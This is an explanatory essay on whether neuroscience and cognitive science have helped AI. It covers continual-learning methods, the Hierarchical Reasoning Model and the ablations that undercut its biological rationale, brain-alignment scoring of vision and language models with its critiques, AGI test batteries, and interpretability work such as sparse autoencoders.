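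According to Communications of the ACM's *Is AI Becoming Sentient?*, the programme's first manager, Hava Siegelmann, was unusually demanding of the biologists she recruited. She wanted mechanisms described in enough detail to write equations and program them, not just a statement that memories move from the hippocampus to the cortex.

One result came from the group of Bruce McNaughton, who helped develop the 1995 theory that the hippocampus replays memories to the neocortex. The safest way to keep a network from forgetting is to mix every old example into the new training, but this soon becomes impractical. McNaughton's group rehearsed only the old examples most similar to the new ones, since those were most likely to be forgotten. In a simple network, this worked as well as full rehearsal with 40% fewer examples, and a later version worked on standard sets of small photographs with up to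 100 categories.

This was useful, but McNaughton himself called the later work an "evolution" of the idea and not a breakthrough. He also said his group began asking how the brain might do the same thing once they saw the method would help machine learning. So part of the biological explanation came after the method, even in a programme designed to carry mechanisms from brains to machines.

DeepMind had already tried a different approach. When a mouse learns a new movement, some of its synapses grow and stay enlarged, which seems to protect the skill. In 2017 James Kirkpatrick and colleagues imitated this with elastic weight consolidation, which makes it costly for a network to change weights that mattered to an earlier task. While the network learns the new task, training tries to minimise:

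new error + (*λ*/2) Σ *F*ᵢ(*θ*ᵢ − *θ*ᵢ*)²

*θ*ᵢ is the current value of a weight and *θ*ᵢ* is its value after the old task. *F*ᵢ is the weight's importance, roughly how much the network's old answers would change if that weight changed slightly. *λ* sets how strongly to protect the old task. Suppose *λ* is 2, and two weights have importances of 10 and 0.1. Changing the first by 0.5 adds 10 × 0.25 = 2.5 to the total, but changing the second by the same amount adds only 0.025. Training will therefore mostly change the second.

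Kirkpatrick and colleagues showed that a single network could learn several Atari games in turn this way, though it did not play as well as separate networks trained on one game each. The idea that some connections should become harder to change came from biology, but they derived the formula from probability theory, by treating what the network learned from the first task as the prior for the second. This makes the method a case of loose inspiration.

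Gido van de Ven and Tolias later found a serious limit to elastic weight consolidation. They taught networks the ten digits two at a time, then asked them to identify any digit. Networks using the method got about 20% right, no better than networks with no protection. They had never seen a 1 and a 9 in the same round, so they had never had to tell them apart, and protecting old weights could not help. Networks that rehearsed artificially generated examples of old digits scored over 90%. Siegelmann likewise says in the interview with Communications of the ACM that a network that learns to tell cats from dogs and then elephants from tigers cannot tell elephants from cats if it only protects weights.

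Van de Ven, Siegelmann and Tolias then developed a more brain-like kind of rehearsal in 2020, in which the network regenerates its own internal activity instead of whole pictures. On more complicated images, it worked better than earlier generated rehearsal. But the general problem remains. *The brain as a blueprint* (Etter, 2025), a sympathetic survey of brain-inspired learning, still lists difficulty in accumulating knowledge step by step as a main weakness of standard deep learning.

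### A brain-inspired model that beat bigger ones

The best-tested recent example is the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, or HRM, which the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence announced in June 2025. Wang, Li and colleagues (*Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, 2025) based it on three features of the brain: higher areas of the cortex build on the work of lower ones, different areas operate at different speeds, and feedback connections let the brain refine its first response.

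The HRM has a fast module for details and a slow one for planning, both built from transformer layers. The fast module updates its state twice, then the slow module updates once using the result. Two such cycles make up a round, which ends with an answer. The model can run up to 16 rounds, each starting from where the last left off. Training adjusts the weights after every round.

Wang and colleagues tested the model on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows two or three examples of a grid before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule and gets two attempts at applying it to a new grid. The HRM had only 27 million weights and solved 40.3% of the puzzles in the first version of the test. OpenAI's o3-mini, a much larger model, solved 34.5%. On the harder second version, the HRM solved 5%.

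Wang and colleagues also compared the HRM with the mouse cortex. Neuroscientists have found that activity in higher areas of the mouse cortex varies in more independent ways than activity in lower areas, by a ratio of about 2.25. In the trained HRM, the ratio between the slow and fast modules was 2.98. An untrained copy showed no such difference, so the difference came from training. They called this a close match, which is generous, but they did say the evidence was only correlational.

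ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the puzzles, then tested the model and published the results in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025). The HRM scored 32% on a hidden set of puzzles from the first version and 2% on the second. The first score was impressive for such a small model. But when the testers replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept the rest of the system, the score on the public puzzles fell by only about five percentage points.

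The repeated rounds mattered much more. Going from one round to two raised the score by 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled it. Most of the benefit came during training. A model trained with many rounds did much better than one trained with a single round, even when both used only one round to answer.

ARC Prize also found that the HRM learned mostly from the example grids of the puzzles it was later tested on. When trained on those grids alone, without 560 other puzzles, it still scored 31%. It identified each puzzle by a code and could not work on a puzzle whose code was missing from its training data. Training on the example grids was within the rules, because they did not include the test answers, but it makes the comparison with general-purpose language models less meaningful.

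Ge, Liao and Poggio reached a similar conclusion about the hierarchy in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2025). They work at MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, and Tomaso Poggio helped Marr develop his levels of analysis, so they had no prejudice against learning from brains. They removed the slow module and doubled the number of layers in the fast one. The changed model performed as well as the original or slightly better, and training took 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes.

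### What happened when the biology came out

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, went further and rebuilt the model without appealing to the brain. The Tiny Recursive Model has one two-layer network with about 7 million weights. It scored 44.6% on the first version of ARC-AGI and 7.8% on the second, beating the HRM on both. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that *Less is More* won first place among the papers in that year's competition.

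Trained on only 1,000 examples, the Tiny Recursive Model solved 87.4% of the difficult Sudoku puzzles in a test. A version with separate networks for the fast and slow jobs, as in the HRM, solved 82.4%.

The HRM's learning rule was more harmful. Ordinary backpropagation through a looped network has to keep a record of every step, which Wang and colleagues thought a brain was unlikely to do. They therefore sent the error back through only the last step of each module. When Jolicoeur-Martineau tested this shortcut in the Tiny Recursive Model, the score fell from 87.4% to 56.5%, the largest drop from any feature tested.

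Jolicoeur-Martineau kept two separate states because using one or seven made the scores worse, but the explanation no longer involved a hierarchy or required any knowledge of the cortex. One state holds the model's current answer, and the other holds its working. If the model kept only the answer, the model would lose the steps that led to it. If it kept only the working, it would have to store the answer there too.

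A good score does not show that a design's biological rationale is right. Wang and colleagues compared the HRM with a plain transformer that scored 21%, but by their own account the HRM differed from it in both its hierarchy and its adjustable number of rounds, so the improvement could have come from either. They had also linked nearly every part to the brain, so there would have been some fact about brains to credit whichever part worked. For example, they connected the repeated corrections with brain rhythms that control when learning happens, and the decision to stop with the difference between quick and deliberate thinking.

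A fair test would replace the brain-like part with an ordinary one and keep everything else equal, including the amount of computation. ARC Prize matched the number of weights, but the HRM still did more computation than the transformer, so even its five-point advantage may have had nothing to do with hierarchy. Small models of this kind also need more computation than their size suggests. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that using the same weights repeatedly reduces the number of weights a model needs but not the number of calculations.

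Feedback, one of the HRM's three principles, has arguably survived. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) notes that later analyses credit the model's gains largely to recurrence and not to its explicit hierarchy. But engineers already knew about recurrence, and Google researchers had built a looped transformer with a learned stopping rule in 2018. The HRM's more specific idea, a slow planner guiding a fast worker, has fared worse. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) found that the model tends to settle on the first stable state it reaches, whether or not that state is a correct solution.

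The biological story may still have helped get people to try very small looped networks, and the Tiny Recursive Model would probably not exist without the HRM. But neither model rivals large language models. xAI's Grok 4 already scored higher than both on ARC-AGI in 2025, and by that December OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was solving more than half of the tasks in the benchmark's second version.

### A visual cortex in front of a network

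Some brain-like designs have done better in controlled tests. In 2020 Joel Dapello, Tiago Marques and colleagues attached a model of the primary visual cortex, the area Hubel and Wiesel had studied, to the front of an ordinary convolutional network. The model's fixed filters imitated simple and complex cells, with sizes and angles based on recordings from monkeys, and it added random noise to imitate the variability of real neurons. David Cox, a co-author, had led one of the MICrONS teams, but the model relied on much older data.

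The artificial cortex was meant to make the network harder to fool. An attacker who knows a network's weights can calculate changes to a photograph that a person would hardly notice but that make the network misidentify it. Under a set of such attacks, the ordinary network got about 16% of images right and the one with the artificial cortex got about 51%. The artificial cortex lowered accuracy on normal photographs from about 76% to 72%, and made little difference on images with ordinary damage such as blur.

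This comes much closer to being derived from neuroscience than the HRM did, since measurements of real neurons determined many of the filters' properties. When Dapello and colleagues removed the parts one at a time, they found that the noise contributed most to the network's resistance to attacks. That complicates the biological explanation a little, because an engineer can add noise to a network without studying monkeys' brains. As with dropout, the missing test is a comparison with equally well-tuned noise and filters that are not based on the brain.

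Crick objected that a unit in an artificial network can both excite and inhibit its neighbours. Engineers can now build networks in which each unit does only one or the other. According to Etter, these learn as efficiently as ordinary networks, provided that the inhibition keeps the excitation within a standard range. This helps neuroscientists who want realistic models, but equal efficiency gives engineers no reason to switch.

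Etter acknowledges a long history of failed attempts to put principles from neuroscience into AI, and says backpropagation is still the best way to train networks. He thinks the failures often show how little we understand about the brain's computations. That may well be true, but it makes the case for brain-inspired AI hard to test, because any failure can be blamed on our limited knowledge of the brain rather than on the idea of copying it.

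### Can a language model learn like a child?

Children learn language from far fewer words than language models do. The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, invites researchers to close this gap. The Transmitter's *Machine learning* page describes it as a contest to train models on amounts of text closer to what a child hears by age 13. Its main tracks allow 100 million or 10 million words, whereas leading language models learn from trillions.

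Many entrants in the first year tried to imitate how children learn by giving their models easy material first. The idea has a long history in cognitive science. In 1993 Jeffrey Elman reported that a network could learn a complicated artificial grammar only if it began with simple sentences or a short memory. But in 1999 Douglas Rohde and David Plaut repeated the work and found that starting small gave no advantage and sometimes hurt learning.

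BabyLM's results mostly agree with Rohde and Plaut's. The organisers concluded that ordering the lessons was largely unsuccessful in 2023, with modest gains at best. That year's winners, from the University of Oslo, instead changed how a transformer's layers connect. The 2024 winner was also an engineering improvement, a model that learned both to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones. In the track that combined text with images, which might seem closer to a child's experience, nobody beat the organisers' baseline models.

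Steven Feng, Noah Goodman and Michael Frank tested the order of training data more directly in 2024. They trained models on 29 million words of speech to children, ordered by the child's age, in reverse or at random. The order made little difference, and a mixture of sources worked better than speech to children alone. They concluded that children probably have a better learning algorithm rather than better data. If so, entrants who copied children's data or its order should have copied the algorithm instead, but nobody yet knows what it is.

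The 2024 contest also showed that models did better when their trainers used more computation, often by going over the same text many times. No child hears the same 100 million words repeatedly, so in 2025 the organisers limited entrants to ten passes through the text. They also added a track in which a model could learn by interacting with a teacher. The 2026 round, the fourth, added a track for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese.

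### New companies

Investors still fund such work despite this record. In December 2025 Naveen Rao, who had founded two AI companies, raised $475 million for Unconventional AI, which aims to build computers that approach the energy efficiency of biology. In January 2026 a laboratory called Flapping Airplanes launched with $180 million to develop models that need much less data, citing the brain as proof that this is possible.

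Its founders do not plan to copy the brain closely. They compare today's AI to a large airliner and say they want to build something between that and a bird. This is a more cautious use of neuroscience than the HRM's. The brain shows that learning from little data is possible, and the engineers are free to find their own way to do it.

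## Do AI systems come to resemble brains without being designed to?

Engineers who ignore biology may still build something that works like a brain. This happened when dopamine neurons turned out to signal something very like the errors used in temporal-difference learning. If such cases are common, AI and neuroscience can stay connected through their results. Neuroscientists would get models of the brain as a by-product of engineering, and engineers could check their methods against a system known to work.

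Gershman thinks AI researchers should look for this kind of convergence rather than for inspiration. He considers it most useful as an extra test when the standard AI tests cannot separate rival algorithms. But resemblance to the brain is only a clue, since a good algorithm may have no counterpart in the brain and a poor one may have one. He also warns against reducing the brain to a single number that researchers can optimise, though neuroscientists already have such numbers. He cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

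### How to score a resemblance

To compare a language model with the parts of the brain that process language, a neuroscientist can play stories to people in a functional MRI (fMRI) scanner, which tracks blood oxygen in thousands of small blocks of brain tissue. She gives the model the same stories and saves the activity of its artificial neurons. For each block, a program finds the weighted sum of the model's activity that best fits the recordings from most of the stories. It then uses those weights to predict the block's response to the rest. The raw score is the correlation between the predicted and recorded responses, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if they are unrelated.

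Brain recordings are noisy, so even a perfect model would score less than 1. Researchers therefore divide the raw score by a noise ceiling, the best correlation that the noise allows. Antonello, Vaidya and Huth (2023), in *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI*, estimated it by playing one story to each person ten times and using this formula:

ceiling = 1 / √(1 + noise / (*N* × signal))

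*N* is the number of repeats, and the noise and signal are the amounts of variation each contributes. If a single recording has 7.8 times as much noise as signal, ten repeats give a ceiling of 1 / √1.78 = 0.75. A model with a raw correlation of 0.45 then scores 0.45 ÷ 0.75 = 0.6. The share of variation explained is the square of the correlation, so this model explains 36% of what a perfect model would, not 60%.

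The program can combine thousands of artificial neurons in whatever way fits best. A high score therefore shows that the model contains information that helps predict brain activity, but not that any of its neurons behaves like a real one.

### Image networks got closer, then stopped

In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues compared image networks with recordings from monkeys' inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system important for recognising objects. Networks that recognised objects better also predicted the neurons' responses better. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) recounts that a network trained only to classify objects even predicted these responses better than one trained to predict them. Neuroscientists could reasonably hope that engineers' progress on image networks would keep giving them better models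 of vision.

By 2023 this was no longer happening. In *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) tested 135 networks and found that they had become worse at predicting the responses of inferotemporal neurons as they became more accurate on ImageNet, the photographs used in the contest AlexNet won. Their own recordings covered only 95 neurons in two monkeys, each shown 14 images, but the same pattern appeared in three public datasets. The 2025 article puts the turning point at about 70% accuracy, when the best networks explained roughly half of the variation in the neurons' responses.

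One likely reason is that accurate networks and people use different evidence. Linsley and his collaborators asked people to mark the parts of a picture that helped them recognise the object. The most accurate networks relied more on other things, such as backgrounds and watermarks. When the researchers trained networks to use the parts that people had marked, the networks predicted the activity of the monkeys' neurons better. So networks can be accurate without the decline, and the training seems to have mattered more than the architecture.

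Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, found a plateau instead of a decline. They compared more than 600 networks with eight sets of recordings from monkeys and people, and fitted curves that in their simplest form are:

*S* = *E* − *AX*^(−*α*)

*S* is the resemblance score, *X* is the amount of training data or computation, and *E* is the level that the score approaches but never exceeds as *X* grows. *A* sets how far below *E* the curve starts, and *α* sets how quickly it rises. If *α* were 0.25, halving the remaining distance to *E* would take 16 times as much data.

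With little training, a network modelled on the visual cortex did well and outperformed vision transformers. With more training, the transformers caught up and could overtake it, as they did in ordinary image recognition.

The two groups may disagree about whether the resemblance has levelled off or declined partly because Linsley's group ranked existing networks by accuracy, while Gokce's varied the amount of training under controlled conditions. Either way, engineers are no longer getting more brain-like vision just by improving their networks. The networks' behaviour may still be getting more human-like, though. An earlier analysis, *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024), found that as models got larger, their answers on object-recognition tasks kept getting closer to people's after their match with neurons had levelled off.

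Gokce and colleagues could raise the scores further by training networks on brain recordings as well as photographs. This may be useful to neuroscientists, but the resulting resemblance is not convergence, because the designers aimed for it. It also shows why Gershman's warning matters, since a high score is evidence that an algorithm is on the right track only if nobody trained the algorithm to get it.

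### Do larger language models fit the brain better?

Language models at first seemed to repeat the early success of vision models. In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 models with three sets of brain recordings. The better a model was at predicting the next word, the better it tended to predict brain activity, and OpenAI's GPT-2 XL reached the noise ceiling on one of the sets. The researchers took these results as evidence that prediction shapes how the brain understands language.

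Antonello and colleagues then found that the fit improved by about 15% as models grew from 125 million to 30 billion weights. It levelled off in larger models, which they thought might be because they had too few brain scans to fit so many artificial neurons. The amount of brain data made far more difference than model size. The score more than doubled when they had ten times as many stories to fit.

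A larger model also gives the fitting program more neurons to combine, which can raise the model's score even if it is no more like a brain. To correct for this, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *From Language to Cognition*, selected the same number of neurons, usually 128, from each of eight models with between 14 million and 6.9 billion weights. Size then no longer reliably predicted the fit. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), a review, describes another study in which the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed after a similar correction. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) used brain recordings from 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, Chinese or French, and found no consistent gain in fit between about 7 billion and 14 billion weights.

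AlKhamissi and colleagues also tested their models at 34 points during training. The fit with the brain's language areas peaked after about 2 to 8 billion tokens, although training continued to about 300 billion. It rose as the models learned grammar, then levelled off while they kept improving at reasoning and knowledge of the world. This need not mean the models were becoming less like the brain as a whole. People with damage to the language areas can often still reason and do arithmetic, so the models may have gone on to learn things that other parts of the brain handle.

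Larger models did resemble the brain more closely in a study of timing. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with magnetic recordings of three people's brains as they listened to ten hours of audiobooks. A model's early layers best matched the brain's first responses to a word, and its deeper layers matched later responses. In one family of models, the correlation between a layer's depth and the time of its best match rose from 0.44 with 14 million weights to 0.96 with 12 billion, then began to level off. The researchers compressed every layer's activity to 50 numbers, so the larger models did not benefit simply from having more neurons. Mamba, a model without attention, showed the same order, so attention is not necessary for it. Larger models do seem to become more brain-like up to a certain size,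 which depends on what researchers measure.

### Are the scores measuring something simpler?

Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, reanalysed the three datasets from the 2021 study and found two serious problems.

One was the way researchers had divided the data. Brain recordings made a few seconds apart tend to be similar, partly for reasons unrelated to language. Suppose a person reads a passage of four sentences, and researchers fit a model to the responses to the first, second and fourth. The model can then predict the response to the third fairly well just by treating neighbouring sentences as similar. Hadidi and colleagues built a model that did only this and contained no information about language. With the data divided this way, it matched or beat GPT-2 XL on all three datasets. When they held out whole passages, their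 model's score fell to zero. GPT-2 XL's score also fell, but stayed above zero.

The other problem was that simple features explained most of what remained. On one dataset, three features together accounted for over 85% of the variation that GPT-2 XL explained: the position of each sentence, the rate at which words arrived, and a fixed list of numbers for each word that ignored its context. On the other two, position and word rate alone accounted for over 80% and nearly 100%. Among models that take context into account, those that were better at predicting the next word no longer predicted brain activity reliably better. The best-known evidence that brains and language models share a method therefore did not hold up when the researchers reanalysed the data it came from.

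Hadidi and colleagues do not extend this verdict to the whole field. Of the 28 studies they reviewed that used other datasets, only one divided its data in the faulty way. Studies with longer stories also often find that better next-word predictors fit the brain better. Position may also partly reflect real language processing, because readers build up a sentence's meaning gradually.

Holding out whole passages also makes the test harder because a model must then predict responses to unfamiliar topics. *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity* reports that doing so lowered the score from about 0.35 to 0.10, but its data could not show how much of the fall came from each cause. AlKhamissi and colleagues held out whole topics and found that trained models still scored about twice as high as untrained ones. Features such as position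 may well explain the half of the score that untrained models achieve, but they cannot easily explain the benefit of training.

Other replies try to show that the resemblance matters. Parra (2026), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, found the resemblance only in models trained on human language. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) reports that models deliberately trained to fit the brain poorly became worse at language tasks, and concludes that resemblance to the brain is necessary for good performance. But if the brain and the model both represent the meanings of words, training that damages this information will hurt the model even if the two process it differently.

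*Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (2026) cites better evidence, an experiment in which Greta Tuckute and colleagues used a language model to find sentences that would strongly excite or suppress people's language areas. The sentences had the intended effects, so the model had captured something about the brain that holds for new material. This does not show that brains learn by predicting words. Antonello and Huth have argued that brains and models may represent the same features of language without sharing an objective.

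*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) set a much stricter standard. A model had to beat several controls, reproduce the pattern of similarities between brains, lose accuracy in specific ways when a feature was removed, and come reasonably close to the noise ceiling. None of the 146 comparisons passed. But in one of the three main datasets, one person's brain could not reliably pass the pattern test against another's, so little can be inferred from a model's failure there.

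Critics of the vision results make a similar argument. If every animal in a set of photographs stands on grass, a system that recognises animals and one that recognises grass will look alike. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* shows that hidden regularities in a set of images can produce high similarity scores between systems that classify objects in quite different ways. *Only Brains Align with Brains* reports that even top-ranked vision models often fail to reproduce how activity in one brain region relates to activity in others, although this pattern is very stable from person to person. A model may therefore be useful for predicting brain activity even if it is a poor explanation of how the brain works.

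### Features and circuits

A specific feature that appears in both a network and a brain is easier to interpret than an overall score. Patel gives the example of high-low frequency detectors, artificial neurons that respond when one side of a small region has fine detail and the other is smooth or blurred. This helps to find the edge of an object against an out-of-focus background. Researchers first noticed these detectors in AlexNet and other image networks, and neuroscientists later observed similar cells in the visual cortex of mice. The detectors emerged during training without anyone designing them, though the networks' architecture was already partly based on the visual cortex.

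Theorists have also found mathematical parallels between transformers and the brain. In 2020 Hubert Ramsauer and colleagues showed that attention is equivalent to one step of recall in a modern version of Hopfield's memory network, which recovers a whole pattern from a fragment. Suppose the network stores the patterns (2, 2) and (2, −2), and receives the cue (0, 1). It scores each pattern against the cue, as a transformer scores keys against a query, and gets 2 and −2. Softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.98 and 0.02. The weighted average of the patterns is about (2, 1.93), which is close to the first pattern. In this parallel, the tokens of the current text are the memories. Dmitry Krotov and Hopfield showed how ordinary synapses could do the calculation, but their circuit needs a separate neuron for every memory.

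In 2021, James Whittington, Joseph Warren and Tim Behrens related transformers to an existing model of the hippocampus. Their transformer learned to predict what it would encounter as it moved around a simulated space, and some of its artificial neurons came to resemble the rat brain cells that represent location. But they had to put back some of the recurrence that Vaswani and colleagues had removed, by replacing the usual position markers with ones that the model updated after each movement.

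In 2023 Leo Kozachkov, Ksenia Kastanenka and Krotov worked out how neurons could perform attention with the help of astrocytes, cells that wrap around synapses. The difficult step for neurons is dividing each score by the total of all the scores. An astrocyte touches a huge number of synapses, so it could in principle add up their activity and adjust them all. The theory assumes that astrocytes respond to synapses in the right proportions and change the synapses' strength accordingly. The researchers offered this as a hypothesis for experimenters to test.

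In *Are brains and AI converging?*, Sejnowski draws a looser analogy between the way a transformer's output feeds back into its input and the loops between the cortex and the basal ganglia, structures that help to select and sequence actions. He suggests that the basal ganglia might play the role that attention plays in a transformer.

Theorists have matched attention to a general theory of memory, the hippocampus, astrocytes and the basal ganglia. Some of these ideas are compatible, and the hippocampal model uses a Hopfield-like memory. But attention is a weighted average based on similarity. An operation that general is easy to find somewhere in a brain, especially if theorists can choose which details to change.

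## Where does AI research still use cognitive science and neuroscience?

Researchers use the study of minds and brains to examine AI that engineers have already built. Some compare networks with brain recordings, some borrow psychologists' tests, and others look inside models with methods that neuroscientists developed to study animals. Matthew Botvinick's work at DeepMind reflects the shift towards this use. He co-wrote the 2017 paper on using neuroscience to build AI and the company's 2026 paper on using cognitive science to measure it.

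### Intelligence tests for machines

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI with mental abilities at least as broad and as strong as a well-educated adult's. It measures these abilities using Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by giving people many different tests and finding which scores tend to rise and fall together. The theory has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Kevin McGrew, one of the theory's main developers, co-authored the paper.

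Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities and made each worth 10% of the total score. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but only 4 out of 10 for working memory and 0 for storing new long-term memories. The storage tests include recalling a story later and remembering a user's corrections without being reminded.

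The list of abilities comes from psychology, but the way of combining their scores does not. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the theory is independent of AI but the choice of tests and weights is not. Adding up the scores lets strengths hide a serious weakness. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) tries to correct this by comparing different kinds of average. For example, if we multiplied GPT-5's ten scores together and took the tenth root, its total would be zero, because at least one of the scores is zero. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that the total can mislead, and recommend reporting all ten scores.

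A bigger problem is that the theory describes how abilities vary among people. A person who knows a lot of mathematics must have been able to store new memories, at least while learning it. GPT-5 acquired its mathematics in training and then stopped learning, so it could score 10 for mathematics and 0 for storing new memories. We therefore can't assume that we can infer as much about a machine's other abilities from a high score as we could about a person's.

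In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) proposed DeepMind's version, which also lists ten abilities, including social cognition and metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking). They would give the same tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then report the percentage of these adults that each system outperforms on each ability.

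The profiles in their paper are hypothetical because good tests of several abilities don't exist yet. Google announced a contest to develop them in *Measuring progress toward AGI*. One ability that lacks a good test is attention in the psychological sense, which a transformer doesn't necessarily have just because it uses a calculation called attention.

Burnell and colleagues cite Marr to explain that they measure what a system can do, not how it does it. They don't base their memory tests on the usual division between short-term and long-term memory, because those mechanisms may be unique to humans. They use psychology to decide what to test, but deliberately leave engineers free to build the system however they like.

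### Controls from a horse and some babies

A model can get the right answers in a way the tester did not expect. Psychologists who study animals and infants often face the same problem, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thinks AI researchers should copy their solutions. She argued this in a 2025 NeurIPS lecture, which she summarises in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*.

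One of her examples is Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out answers with his hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oscar Pfungst showed that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when he could not see the questioner's face. Hans was reading tiny changes of expression that showed when to stop tapping.

Another example is a 2007 study in which babies watched a puppet struggle up a hill. They preferred a puppet that helped it up over one that pushed it down, apparently because they liked helpful behaviour. Five years later, another group noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill, but only in the helping scene. When they moved the bounce to the pushing scene, the babies preferred the puppet that pushed. The original researchers disputed this explanation, but in 2024 a replication in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for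 the helper.

Mitchell and Martha Lewis used a similar control to test a 2023 claim by Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu that GPT-3 matched or beat people on several tests of analogy. One test included questions such as "If abc changes to abd, what should pqrs change to?" The answer is pqrt. But the ordinary alphabet appears so often in training data that a model might answer correctly without being able to apply the same idea elsewhere.

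Lewis and Mitchell therefore rearranged the alphabet and included the new order in the question. Suppose b and u swap places, so that the alphabet begins a, u, c, d and later runs s, t, b, v. If auc changes to aud, then rst should change to rsb, because b now follows t. People did about as well as before, but GPT-3 and later GPT models did much worse. The original scores were weaker evidence of a general ability to make analogies than they had seemed.

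Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that the new problems also tested counting, because the solver had to work out each letter's position. They found that GPT-4 could solve such problems if it was allowed to write and run code. Developmental psychologists would recognise this argument, because a baby who does not search for a hidden toy may know that the toy still exists but be unable to plan the search. One of Mitchell's six principles for testing AI is to distinguish between having an ability and being able to show it.

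Her group's work on newer models shows why both possibilities matter. The group gave OpenAI's o3 and two rival models puzzles similar to ARC-AGI but simpler, with numbers standing for colours, and asked for the rule as well as the answer. When the models' answers were right, they stated the intended rule only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. Some of the models' rules depended on which numbers stood for the colours, which should have been irrelevant. When the models saw pictures instead, they did badly, but they sometimes stated the right rule and then failed to draw the grid. Judging the models by accuracy alone would therefore overrate their reasoning with numbers and underrate it with pictures.

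This kind of work is reaching NeurIPS, AI's main conference. Mitchell's publications page lists two papers on evaluating abstract reasoning for its 2026 meeting. But she says AI researchers still rarely repeat and challenge each other's experiments as the researchers studying infants did, partly because reviewers dismiss such work as incremental.

### Recording from a model and switching parts off

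Hubel and Wiesel learned what a cell does by recording from it while they showed a cat different patterns. Researchers can study an artificial neuron in the same way, by giving the model a lot of text and noting which passages make the neuron respond. In language models, the results are often confusing. In 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic described a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

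One explanation is that a model represents more features than it has neurons, so each neuron has to help represent several. Bricken and colleagues separated the features with a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network based on an idea from vision research.

In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field tried to explain why simple cells in the visual cortex respond to lines and edges at particular angles. They proposed that the cortex describes each scene with as few active cells as possible. Their program rebuilt small patches of nature photographs by adding together patterns from a set, and gradually adjusted the patterns to make the patches accurate while using few patterns at a time. In a simple form, the quantity to minimise is:

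cost = Σ(*x*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)² + *λ* Σ|*a*ⱼ|

Here *x*ᵢ is the brightness of a pixel and *y*ᵢ is its brightness in the rebuilt patch, so the first sum measures the error. *a*ⱼ is how strongly the program uses pattern *j*, and *λ* sets the penalty for activity. Most of the patterns the program learned resembled the receptive fields of simple cells, even though Olshausen and Field did not design the program to look for edges.

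A sparse autoencoder does this with the activity of a model's neurons instead of pixels. Suppose two neurons have activities of 0.6 and 0.8, and the autoencoder has three features, A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). It could rebuild the activity exactly by combining 0.6 of A with 0.8 of B, for a total of 1.4, or by using 1 of C. The penalty favours C because 1 is less than 1.4. A researcher could not have identified C by looking at either neuron alone.

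Bricken and colleagues used this method to separate the activity of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, most of which were much easier to interpret than the neurons. One feature responded to Arabic script and another to DNA sequences.

The method also descends from work in engineering. In 1993 Stéphane Mallat and Zhifeng Zhang published a way to describe a signal using a few waveforms from a large "dictionary", and researchers who use sparse autoencoders often call their work dictionary learning. But the researchers who applied the method to language models also cited Olshausen and Field, so its link to neuroscience is better documented than most of the links claimed between neuroscience and the models themselves. *Cognitive Psychology for AI Evaluation*, from CFI, a research centre at Cambridge, goes too far in suggesting that research on models' inner mechanisms does not draw on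 the methods of the cognitive sciences.

Neuroscientists also disable cells to find out whether an animal needs them. In March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic combined this approach with a relative of the sparse autoencoder to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhymes. They gave it a line about a carrot that ended in "grab it", and it added a line that ended in "rabbit". A feature for "rabbit" was active before the model wrote the first word of the new line, although the researchers had expected it to choose the rhyme only at the end. When they suppressed that feature, the model ended the line with "habit" instead. It had planned the rhyme in advance, which the researchers could not have learned from the finished poem alone.

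Recording a neuron's activity without also disabling the neuron can mislead researchers about its importance. In 2018 Ari Morcos and colleagues at DeepMind deleted neurons from image networks and found that those with an obvious preference, such as for cats, mattered no more to the network's accuracy than those that were hard to interpret.

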